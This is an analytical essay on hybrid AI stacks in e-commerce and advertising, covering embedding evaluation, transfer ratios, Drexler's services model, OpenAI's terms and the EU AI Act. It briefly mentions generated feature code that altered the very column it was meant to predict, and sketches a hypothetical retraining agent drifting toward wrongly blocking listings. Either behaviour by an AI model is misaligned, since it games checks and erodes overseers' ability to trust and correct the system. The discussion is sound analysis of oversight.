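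Permutation importance comes closer to simulating the outage. Engineers shuffle one input across the rows of the test set, so that the grey jumper might get a teapot's vector, and record how much worse the predictions become. This requires no retraining, so it takes little compute even with hundreds of inputs. But it measures how much the trained ranker relies on an input, not whether the ranker needs it. If two columns hold the same information and the ranker uses only one, shuffling that column makes the predictions much worse, while retraining without it doesn't, because the ranker can use the other column.

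*DashCLIP*, from the American delivery company DoorDash, reports both kinds of measurement. Its engineers took BLIP, a general-purpose image–text model, and trained it further on 400,000 of DoorDash's products. They then trained a matching query encoder on 32 million relevance labels from a GPT-3.5 model they had fine-tuned on human judgments. When they shuffled the inputs of the advertising ranker, the most important were the query embedding, the product embedding and the customer's purchases over the past 84 days, in that order. All three were far more important than any existing feature.

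Comparing separately trained rankers gives a more modest picture:

| Ranker | AUC |
|---|---|
| Existing features only | 0.7731 |
| With product and query embeddings and their similarity | 0.7741 |
| With purchase history as well | 0.7787 |
| The same inputs, but vectors that start out random | 0.7731 |

The embeddings and purchase history top the feature importance list but raise AUC by only 0.0056. Several features that count past events for a query also moved down the list when the query embedding was added. The ranker probably switched from those counts to the embedding, which covers much of the same information.

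The last row is a control with the same extra layers and purchase history, but the ranker has to learn the vectors itself, and it gains nothing. The improvement therefore depends on the pretrained vectors and not on the bigger network. Most of it also depends on purchase history, which is DoorDash's own data. The ranker improved by 0.0069 for customers with a purchase history and by 0.0019 for those without.

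In a ten-day live test, the new ranker raised the click rate by 3.73%, the conversion rate by 4.06% and advertising revenue by 1.46%. The control was the old ranker, so these gains are the combined effect of all the changes.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained only on frozen embeddings. The 0.68 in the marketplace example is a probe's score, so it measures what a simple model can extract from the embedding. The full ranker may already have that information.

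A probe can also score well by learning patterns that have little to do with the question. A linear probe on 256 numbers has 257 parameters, enough to fit almost any yes-or-no labels on 257 training listings, so its score on the training data means very little. Even on new listings, a large probe may identify the brand from the embedding and predict that brand's usual label.

A control task checks for this. The marketplace could flip a coin for each brand and give the result as a label to all of that brand's listings, in both the training and the test data. The labels mean nothing, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized the brands. Suppose two probes get these AUCs:

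| Probe | Real labels | Coin-flip labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Large neural network | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The neural network scores higher on the real labels, but it also memorizes brands very well, so its score is weaker evidence that the embedding encodes what makes a listing appealing.

Netflix uses a linear probe to choose which video embeddings are worth testing. Each show or film has several preview clips, and the probe predicts which would be most popular if Netflix showed everyone the same one. It receives only the clips' embeddings, without the title or cast. The labels come from a small share of traffic in which Netflix chooses clips at random with known probabilities, so the old recommender's choices don't affect them.

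The probe picked the winner 25.90 percentage points more often than chance with MediaFM, which combines pictures, sound and dialogue, and 18.75 points more often with SeqCLIP, which uses only pictures. Netflix then put both through full tests against a recommender that knew clips only by their IDs:

| Embedding | Probe, points above chance | Offline estimate | Live streaming lift |
|---|---|---|---|
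| SeqCLIP | 18.75 | +0.332% | +0.187% |
| MediaFM | 25.90 | +0.380% | +0.193% |

All three measures rank MediaFM first, but this is weak evidence that the probe predicts the later results. With only two candidates, two later tests would both agree with the probe a quarter of the time by chance. The probe also didn't predict the size of the gap, since MediaFM's probe score is 38% higher than SeqCLIP's but its live lift is only 3% higher. One embedding can be much more informative than another by itself and still add almost nothing more to a recommender that already has other data.

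Netflix's engineers use the probe only to rule out candidates. They say it has not yet ruled out one that would have won, but they report full tests of only the top two, so this is hard to verify.

### How much of an upgrade arrives

The third question matters most to a company that is deciding whether to pay for a larger upstream model. The transfer ratio answers it:

transfer ratio = improvement in the serving model / improvement in the upstream model

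Zheng and colleagues measure both improvements at Meta in normalized entropy, which is a model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average click rate. Lower is better. Suppose the marketplace upgrades its upstream model twice:

| Upgrade | Upstream model | Serving model | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.800 to 0.790 | 0.850 to 0.847 | 0.003 / 0.010 = 30% |
| Second | 0.790 to 0.770 | 0.847 to 0.843 | 0.004 / 0.020 = 20% |

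The ratio fell, but the second upgrade still helped shoppers more than the first. A falling ratio means that each further unit of improvement upstream brings less improvement downstream, which becomes a problem when upstream improvements also get more expensive.

A student can be close to its teacher, as Meituan's was, and still capture little of the teacher's next improvement.

Meta's upstream model predicts clicks, so engineers can score it the same way as the serving model. An encoder doesn't predict clicks, so the team has to choose how to score it. *PALATE*, also from DoorDash, shows how much that choice matters. Its model reads the sequence of businesses a customer has clicked on or ordered from, learns to predict the next few, and passes the customer's embedding to the advertising ranker. Most orders go to places the customer already uses, so DoorDash tried giving new businesses nine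 times the weight of repeats in training.

Training with the extra weight cut the model's overall Recall@10, the share of correct businesses that appear in its top ten guesses, by 20.4%, but raised it by 29.1% for businesses that were new to the customer. In the ranker for DoorDash's home page, the embedding trained without the extra weight added nothing, while the new one raised AUC by 0.59%. The transfer ratio would therefore be negative if measured with overall recall and positive if measured with recall on new businesses. These results come from single runs, but a plausible explanation for them is that the ranker already had hundreds of counts of past clicks and orders, so an embedding that mostly predicted repeat orders had little to add.

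### Why one score passes on less and less

Zheng and colleagues attribute the falling transfer ratio at Meta to soft labels, which pass on only one predicted click probability for each ad shown. They suspect that the large model's extra data makes the problem worse.

A larger upstream model can make more accurate predictions without improving the serving model. Suppose the serving model has the same inputs for two shoppers. The upstream model also has data on what they do elsewhere in the company's products, and it predicts a 2% chance of a click for one and 6% for the other. The best the serving model can learn from these predictions is 4% for both, which it would eventually have learned from the click logs. If a larger upstream model corrects the predictions to 1% and 7%, the upstream error falls, but the serving model still learns 4%.

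LoopFM's stored embeddings of past events give the two shoppers different inputs, so the serving model can score them differently. Across several pairs of models at Meta, adding the embeddings to the single score roughly doubled the transfer ratio. A doubling could take the ratio from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and only the second would transfer most of the large model's improvement to the small one. In production, LoopFM raised advertising conversions by 0.5% in the half-year after its first launch, and two launches in the next half-year raised them by 1.03% and 1.22%.

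The serving model needs enough capacity to use the embeddings. In one internal test, longer embeddings brought no extra gain while the part of the serving model that processed them stayed narrow. Making that part about three times as wide raised the gain from 0.09% to 0.13%.

Better embeddings may not stop the ratio from falling again. According to Zheng and colleagues' analysis, the upstream model can keep improving after its embeddings have passed on nearly everything the serving model can use. On public data, varying the upstream model's capacity 16-fold changed the serving model's AUC by less than 0.001. Inside Meta, however, the gain from LoopFM kept growing as more computing went into the upstream model.

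### History, extra features and compression

Under Zheng and colleagues' formula for the gain from stored embeddings, the net gain would be 0.011 if history lowered the log loss by 0.010, extra features lowered it by another 0.004, and compression raised it by 0.003.

Giving the serving model the raw history, without any help from the large model, shows how much of the gain comes from history. Zheng and colleagues did this with public advertising data from Taobao, the shopping site. They tested a serving model as large as the upstream one and another whose ID embeddings were a sixteenth of the length:

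| Serving model | Baseline AUC | With raw history | With stored embeddings | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as upstream | 0.5932 | 0.6302 | 0.6319 | 0.6362 |
| Much smaller | 0.5843 | 0.6186 | 0.6233 | 0.6305 |

Giving the serving models raw user history instead of the stored embeddings produced 96% of the embeddings' gain in the larger serving model and 88% in the smaller one. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing what the user had done before. The foundation model's processing accounted for a larger share of the gain in the smaller serving model, which has less capacity to learn from raw IDs.

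Two other tests on the same data support the same conclusion. When the upstream model stored only its predicted click probability for each past event, one number instead of 32, the serving model still got about 85% of the gain. Giving the serving model the full embedding of the event in progress, but none from the past, raised AUC by just 0.0005. A single number per event seems to work well if the serving model has a history of them, so the number of values stored per event may matter less than Zheng and colleagues' hypothesis suggests, at least for small models. The public tests used models of around 6 million parameters, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to models with trillions. Public data also has nothing like the signals from other products that Meta's large model receives, so these tests are unlikely to show how much extra features help.

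Stored embeddings don't always beat a single score. On Amazon product reviews, the single score raised one model's AUC from 0.8386 to 0.8551, while the embeddings alone raised it to only 0.8388. On short-video data, adding embeddings to the single score cut another model's AUC from 0.6998 to 0.6847, below the 0.6877 it reached with neither. Zheng and colleagues call this negative transfer and note that the serving model was already poor at using sequences.

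Updating the upstream model more often can hurt too. When Zheng and colleagues retrained it for each new batch of the Taobao data, its single scores improved but the serving model's AUC fell from 0.6344 to 0.6311. They think this happened because the vectors in one user's history then came from different versions of the model, the same problem a search index has when its vectors come from different encoders.

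### Thinner models at Tencent

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LFM4Ads*, describe a similar arrangement on the advertising platform of Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The upstream model holds 4 terabytes of parameters, about five times as much as the average model it feeds, and learns from tens of billions of records a day. After each event, the system blends the large model's vector for that user and item into one stored vector for the user:

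stored vector ← β × stored vector + (1 − β) × new vector

The weight β shrinks as the time since the user's last event grows, so the vector for a user who returns after a month mostly reflects what they have just done.

The serving models use the upstream model in three ways. A full ranker can take the stored vector as an extra input. A ranker can also start from a copy of the upstream model's layers, which engineers then fine-tune. In the thinnest design, engineers train only one matrix, which matches stored user vectors to stored item vectors. Jiang and colleagues conclude from these designs that "the stronger the foundation model, the thinner the downstream models".

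They compared the designs on a public set of short-video interactions, averaging over eight parts of the app:

| Design | Comparison model | AUC of the comparison | AUC of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranker, stored vector as input | Simpler use of an upstream vector | 0.7275 | 0.7300 |
| Copied and fine-tuned layers | Same ranker trained from scratch | 0.7273 | 0.7288 |
| One matrix on stored vectors | Two towers trained from scratch | 0.6821 | 0.7010 |

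The thinnest design gained the most over its comparison model, but its AUC was 0.029 below the full ranker's. Tencent uses this design to find candidates, where a fast, rough model is enough. The experiments don't vary the strength of the upstream model, so they don't test whether a stronger one would allow thinner downstream models without a loss of quality.

The AUC measurements in this section do not show an input's share of revenue, as one of Tencent's live tests illustrates. When the team removed a nonlinear step from the way a ranker used the stored vector, the ranker's AUC was still 0.0006 higher than that of a ranker with no upstream input, but the value of goods sold through the ads fell. With the nonlinear step, AUC was 0.0010 higher and sales value rose by 1.35%.

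### Live tests that changed something else

In a live test, Autodesk compared a learned recommender, without its language-model features, against hand-written rules. Clicks on the home page's product and industry recommendations rose by 10.3%, clicks on customer stories about AutoCAD by 36.1%, and product orders by 14.8%. The paper presents these results beside a design built around a language model, so a reader could easily credit the language model with these gains.

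Hu and colleagues tested the language-model features offline by training the same recommender with and without them. With the features, the page a visitor went on to choose appeared in the top ten suggestions 9.6 percentage points more often for popular products, and ranked first 6.0 points more often for customer stories. Results for other parts of the site barely changed.

Even this comparison changes the input as well as the model. The language-model path includes events on pages outside the catalog, which the recommender's existing encoder drops or blanks out, so the gain may come partly from the extra events, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The live test compared the learned recommender with hand-written rules. That recommender already used a general-purpose text encoder to represent every page, so a large model probably contributed to the 10.3%, but we can't tell from that comparison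 how much.

DoorDash's launches of the PALATE embedding raised advertising revenue by 0.79% on the home page and 0.94% in search, but each one shipped a retrained ranker with several other changes, so the live gains are, in the paper's words, "not attributable to the embedding alone". The paper's evidence for the embedding is the offline AUC gain, 0.59% on the home page and 0.57% in search, which the team measured by adding features to the ranker one at a time. These figures give the embedding's value for only one order of adding features. An attention module that reads the raw history gained only 0.03% on the home page when added after the embedding, and in search it gained nothing even without the embedding.

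A marketplace can avoid both traps by retraining two rankers on the same day and the same data, with the embedding as the only difference, and sending each half of the traffic. A common rule of thumb for the number of searches each ranker needs is:

n ≈ 16 p (1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the click rate and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. With a click rate of 5%, detecting a 1% relative rise takes about 3 million searches per ranker, less than a day of traffic. Detecting a 0.1% rise, about the size of Netflix's gain from its artwork changes, takes 100 times as many searches, or 30 days of traffic. Searches by the same shopper aren't independent, so the real test would have to run longer.

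### General knowledge or company data

The Meta, Tencent and PALATE results cover only company foundation models, so they don't show what a language model would add. Tencent tested how much data on user behavior adds, starting from an upstream model that received only fixed facts about each user. Adding the user's history with ads raised a downstream model's AUC by 0.042, adding the history with other content raised it by 0.031, and adding both raised it by 0.052.

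Netflix measured the effect of a general-purpose model more cleanly on its search page. CLIP places text and images in one space, so Netflix could add a term to its artwork score without new training. The term measures how well each image matches the search query. The playthrough rate, the share of plays on the search page that viewers carried through, rose by 0.36% compared with the same system without the term. Both versions used CLIP's image embeddings as an input, so the test doesn't measure CLIP's full contribution.

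DoorDash compared its fine-tuned encoder with the BLIP model it started from by training small classifiers on frozen embeddings from each. For sorting products into grocery aisles, the average F1 was 0.801 with BLIP and 0.850 with DoorDash's encoder. For judging whether a product fits a query, it was 0.476 with BLIP and 0.671 with DoorDash's encoder. General knowledge helps much more with sorting products into aisles than with judging which products suit a search. The second comparison somewhat favors DoorDash's encoder, because its test labels come from the same set as the encoder's training labels, and a model wrote most of that set.

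Netflix's MediaFM takes vectors from three existing encoders, for pictures, sound and text, and runs them through a small transformer that Netflix trained on its own catalog. Netflix measured how well different vectors ranked a title's clips by popularity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true order and 0 is no relation. The picture encoder alone scored 0.166. Joining the three encoders' vectors without the transformer lowered the score to 0.121, and adding the transformer raised it to 0.207. In this test, the sound and text encoders helped only when Netflix's transformer combined their vectors with the picture encoder's, and the transformer relied on all three encoders for its input.

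The marketplace could separate the two contributions by training a second encoder of the same design on the same listings and clicks, starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones. If the pretrained encoder adds 0.03 to the ranker's AUC and the one trained from random weights adds 0.02, general pretraining accounts for about 0.01 of the gain and the marketplace's own data for the rest. The split would be different for new listings, which have no clicks to learn from, so the team should measure those separately.

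## Whether a small model fed by a general one is a bounded service

Suppose the marketplace establishes that general pretraining accounts for exactly 0.01 of its ranker's AUC. That figure helps with the budget but doesn't settle what kind of system the marketplace runs. Two engineers could agree on every measurement while one calls the ranker a narrow tool with good inputs and the other calls it the last step of a general model's work.

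### Judging a system by its task

Drexler would side with the first engineer because he judges a service by its task, not by how much knowledge it contains. His 2019 report also separates learning from competence, because a system can use a skill without learning anything at the time. The marketplace's ranker works this way, since all its learning happens in a separate training job.

Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. In 2023, he acknowledged that a single general technology now translates, summarizes, writes code and answers medical questions. He still thought the services model held, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs, which makes them cheaper and more reliable there. In his view, general ability makes narrow services easier to produce. Hybrid stacks fit this view well, since a classifier with 769 parameters can be that small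 only because the encoder has already processed the language.

He also conceded that language models put many skills into one system, which weakens his earlier argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. They can also play the part of an agent with goals if prompted. A general model's narrow role is therefore a choice that developers make and have to maintain.

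### $999 billion once, then $1 billion a task

Matthew Barnett still agrees with much of Drexler's report but thinks it left out foundation models, which were only just emerging when Drexler wrote it. Barnett read the report as saying that companies would train a new model for every task, starting with the tasks that need the least computing. He considers this extremely wasteful once training a model to perform adequately takes around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because it is cheaper to train one general model and adapt it many times.

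He illustrates the point with invented prices. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For n tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are:

from scratch = 1,000 n

general model first = 999 + n

The first task costs $1 trillion whether a company builds from scratch or uses a general model. A hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and $1.099 trillion with the general model. Companies would automate almost nothing until the general model existed, and then a lot very quickly.

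Barnett infers that only a few firms can supply the leading general models, because the fixed cost is so high. He thinks a firm with 100 times less computing than the leader would have effectively no market share. Most of the important AI systems would then be derived from a few general models, and faults in those models might carry over to the systems derived from them. He also sees a possible safety benefit in this concentration, since a few firms are easier to control.

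Barnett's explanation for why companies would still build specialized models is that they cost less to run. After adapting a general model, a company compresses it as far as the task allows. Translation allows a lot of compression, while a chief executive's job might benefit from as much generality as possible. The marketplace also used a small ranker for live scoring to reduce running costs.

Some published systems do share an ancestor. Meituan's teacher, the model that graded the Chinese search logs and one of the safety classifiers for ordinary processors all come from the Qwen family, so a flaw in how Qwen's developers prepare their data could affect search, advertising and moderation at once. But the models that Meta and Tencent use for advertising learn mainly from the behavior of the companies' own users and inherit little from any language model.

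The claim about market share fits less well. Many of the upstream models in these stacks are small and free to download, and probably took far less than a hundredth of the computing used to train today's leading models. Companies use them because fitting a model to the task can matter more than its size. Apple's fine-tuned labeler did far better than a prompted model ten times as large.

Drexler and Barnett disagree less than it first appears, because Drexler is describing what each system does and Barnett is describing where the systems come from. Five classifiers that detect counterfeits can each be a bounded service and still all miss the same fake handbag because they learned from the same teacher model.

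### Who matched the pullover to the jumper?

A shopper searches for a jumper and finds a listing that says only "pullover". Whether the large model did the cognitive work depends on what we mean by "cognitive work".

How much the large model contributed to the search depends on what we count. It supplied most of the knowledge, because its pretraining placed the two words close together. It may have computed nothing when the request arrived, since a compact query encoder, a vector index and a ranker handled the search. Without the large model, today's listings would remain searchable, but a pullover that a seller posts tomorrow would have no vector.

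Someone who translates a menu with a dictionary relies on the lexicographer's knowledge in a similar way. The lexicographer never sees the menu, and the dictionary keeps working after the lexicographer retires, though it slowly goes out of date. It would be odd to say that the lexicographer translated the menu, or to give the person using the dictionary all the credit.

### The offline criterion

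A tempting rule is that a stack is narrow if the large model finishes its work before the request arrives. This offline criterion is easy to check, but it sorts some stacks badly. The table applies three further questions to five of them, and adds what would happen if the large model disappeared:

| Stack | What can it output? | Does the large model see live input? | Who triggers an update? | If the large model disappeared |
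|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-ratio code, written once | One number per listing | No | An engineer | Nothing would change |
| Weapons classifier trained on model-written labels | One probability per listing | No, only past listings | The moderation team | The classifier would work until the policy or the stock changed |
| Nightly embeddings for the ranker | Scores that order existing listings | New listings, but not searches | A schedule | New listings would have no vectors |
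| OneLatent, Kuaishou's recommender | Codes for items in the catalog | Yes, users' recent behavior | The users, by what they do | Saved suggestions would go stale |
| Large query encoder, run online | One vector per search | Yes, each new search | Every uncached search | Searches by meaning would fail for new queries |

All five do a bounded amount of work per request, so they meet the definition of an AI service. Only the last one fails the offline criterion, because its query encoder runs while the shopper waits. That seems wrong, since the encoder can only output a vector, which only affects which listings come back. OneLatent meets the criterion even though a language model continually processes users' recent actions and selects what to show them.

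Precomputing can also move almost any work offline. Suppose the million most common queries make up 60% of the marketplace's searches. A large model could grade the 500 candidates for each query in advance. At 50 milliseconds per pair, the 500 million pairs would take about 289 chip-days, or about a month on ten chips. Shoppers making those searches would then see the large model's own ranking, even though the model did not run while they waited. The offline criterion is therefore a better guide to the price of computing than to whose judgment the shopper receives.

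It also overlooks what the large model produces. The price-ratio code is probably the safest entry in the table once an engineer has reviewed it. But a program, unlike a vector, can do anything that the machine running it permits, including altering the column it is supposed to help predict, as some generated code did in the tests of feature-writing methods. The stack that is most clearly offline therefore needs the most careful check before it goes live.

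### A recommendation prepared a moment earlier

Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *OneLatent*, describe a system that recommends advertisements for local services on Kuaishou. It starts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a general-purpose language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and learns from a teacher model that writes explanations:

1. The team gives each item a three-part code, made by repeated clustering as in Kuaishou's earlier *QARM* system, and trains the model to translate between codes and descriptions.
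2. The teacher explains past choices from three angles. In one, it receives only a person's profile and history and guesses what they might want. In another, it also receives the item they chose and rates the match from 1 to 5. In the third, it says which earlier signals account for the choice.
3. The small model receives the profile and history, followed by a marker for the angle and three special tokens, and learns to reproduce the explanations. It never receives the chosen item as an input.
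4. The team then trains it to output the code of the next item directly after the three tokens.

In use, the model writes no explanation. It processed 872 test cases in 3.17 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning first took 55.59 seconds. The faster model's top 64 suggestions included the correct code 19.9% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the same base model trained without the teacher's explanations.

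The three tokens contribute little of this by themselves. When the team replaced them with random ordinary tokens, the rate was still between 19.4% and 19.5% in two of the trials. Most of the benefit of the teacher's explanations therefore seems to be in the small model's weights, where the teacher's influence remains after the teacher is removed.

Even this fast model was too slow to run for every request, so Kuaishou runs it after people act. A scheduler chooses whose suggestions to refresh based on how valuable the user is and how strong the behavior was, and it caps the number of model runs per second. The model receives the person's profile, history and current context, which may include searches, comments and private messages. Kuaishou caches the resulting items. When the person next opens the app, the system combines them with candidates from its other retrieval methods, and one ranker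 chooses among them all. If a refresh is late, the previous suggestions stay in place.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that the system raised advertising revenue by 9.6% over strong existing recommenders in a live test. So the model does affect what people see, and its effect depends on what they did very recently. But it can only name items in the catalog, and the ranker can reject all of them. These limits matter more for judging how bounded the system is than the fact that the model runs just before the request instead of during it.

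### When an agent does the retraining

In most of these systems, people decide what the small model learns from and when a new version goes live, but companies have started to automate parts of this. JD.com uses a large model's disagreements with the live classifier to pick training examples, and Teads had Claude propose changes to an encoder's training recipe. Neither system is an agent that chooses the data, retrains the model and deploys it by itself, but such parts could be combined into one.

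Each week, the marketplace could have such an agent read the past week's logs, choose 50,000 listings, label them, retrain the counterfeit classifier, and switch to the new version if it scored better. The classifier would still output one probability per listing, so someone inspecting a single request would see no difference. But a general model would now be reading live data and indirectly deciding what happens to a million listings a day.

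Drexler treats developing new services as a service in itself, so one retraining run with a fixed budget and a fixed test would qualify. A standing instruction to keep raising sales would not, because it has no end point.

A long series of bounded steps can also go a long way. Suppose the agent treats every blocked listing as a confirmed counterfeit, so that honest listings resembling the blocked ones get blocked next. If 0.5% of honest listings trigger a false alarm at first, and the rate grows by a tenth each week, then after 20 weeks it is:

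0.5% × 1.1²⁰ = 3.4%

That is about 34,000 honest listings blocked a day instead of 5,000. A rule that compares each version with the one before might approve all 20 updates, because each changes so little. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch the drift. So would having people label 1,000 random listings each month, including blocked ones, because they would find about 34 wrongly blocked listings instead of five. The agent must not be able to edit those labels or choose the sample.

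The 2019 report already listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior in systems of services as a subject for further study. In a loop like this one, the classifier has no goal of its own, yet the marketplace becomes steadily harsher, as if an agent were pushing it that way.

### What OpenAI lets its customers train

Contracts define the boundary differently. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses bars customers from using output from OpenAI's models to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as embeddings and classifiers, provided the customer does not distribute them or sell them to others. Customers may also fine-tune models through OpenAI's own services.

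The exception is at least as old as OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). The public agreement now in force took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's US government version, approved on 30 April 2026, has the same ban and exception, so the public version very likely has them too. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the agreement where the two conflict, but they contain no rule about training models on output.

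Most of the marketplace's small models would be allowed under these terms. A knitwear ranker hardly competes with OpenAI, so it doesn't need the exception. A moderation classifier might need it, since OpenAI offers its own moderation tools, but the exception covers the classifier as long as the marketplace keeps it in-house. If the marketplace sold the same classifier to other shops, the exception would no longer cover it. A small chatbot for sellers, trained on synthetic conversations from an OpenAI model, could fall under the ban because its main purpose is not to sort data.

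A compact query encoder that imitates OpenAI's vectors is a harder case. The exception mentions embeddings but applies only to the ban on competing models. A separate clause prohibits "model extraction or stealing attacks" and has no such exception. Training an encoder to reproduce a few million query vectors for in-house search seems far from an attack, though a careful team would ask OpenAI first. A customer who breaks these restrictions loses the protection of the agreement's exclusion of lost profits and other indirect damages.

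OpenAI also assigns its rights in the output to the customer. When an agreement ends, it deletes the customer's content within 30 days, with some exceptions, so the marketplace should keep its own copies of its labels if it wants to train the next classifier on them.

### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats general-purpose AI models separately from the AI systems that companies build with them. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave the duties for the model with the upstream provider and give the duties for the system to a company that integrates the model into a product.

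Under the European Commission's test, a general-purpose model must have been trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and must be able to generate language, images from text, or video. A narrow model falls outside the category even if its training used as much computing. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, gives speech transcription as an example.

By that test, the marketplace's ranker and classifiers are clearly not general-purpose models. Its encoder probably isn't one either, however large, because it outputs vectors. Meta's advertising model has trillions of parameters but predicts clicks, so it probably wouldn't count either. A language model with less than a thousandth as many parameters, such as the one OneLatent starts from, might count if its training used enough computing.

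A company that changes a general-purpose model can itself become a provider of one. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the change must significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The thresholds are 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

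Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. If the marketplace fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 2 million listings of 500 tokens each, the total would be:

6 × 0.8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 7,000 times more. If the model's size doesn't change, the rule roughly means training on a third as much text as the original developer used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will therefore not create these duties, and that a company that crosses the line has limited ones. The limits do not apply to models with systemic risk. Companies that modify them must meet the full set of systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

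The distinction is easiest to apply when the general model runs inside the product, as a query encoder does during a search. It is harder to apply to a teacher model that generated labels a year ago. A small BERT trained on those labels contains none of the teacher's weights, so it is hard to call it a modified version of the teacher. The marketplace would still be responsible for the classifier as part of its own system, including any mistakes it learned from the teacher.
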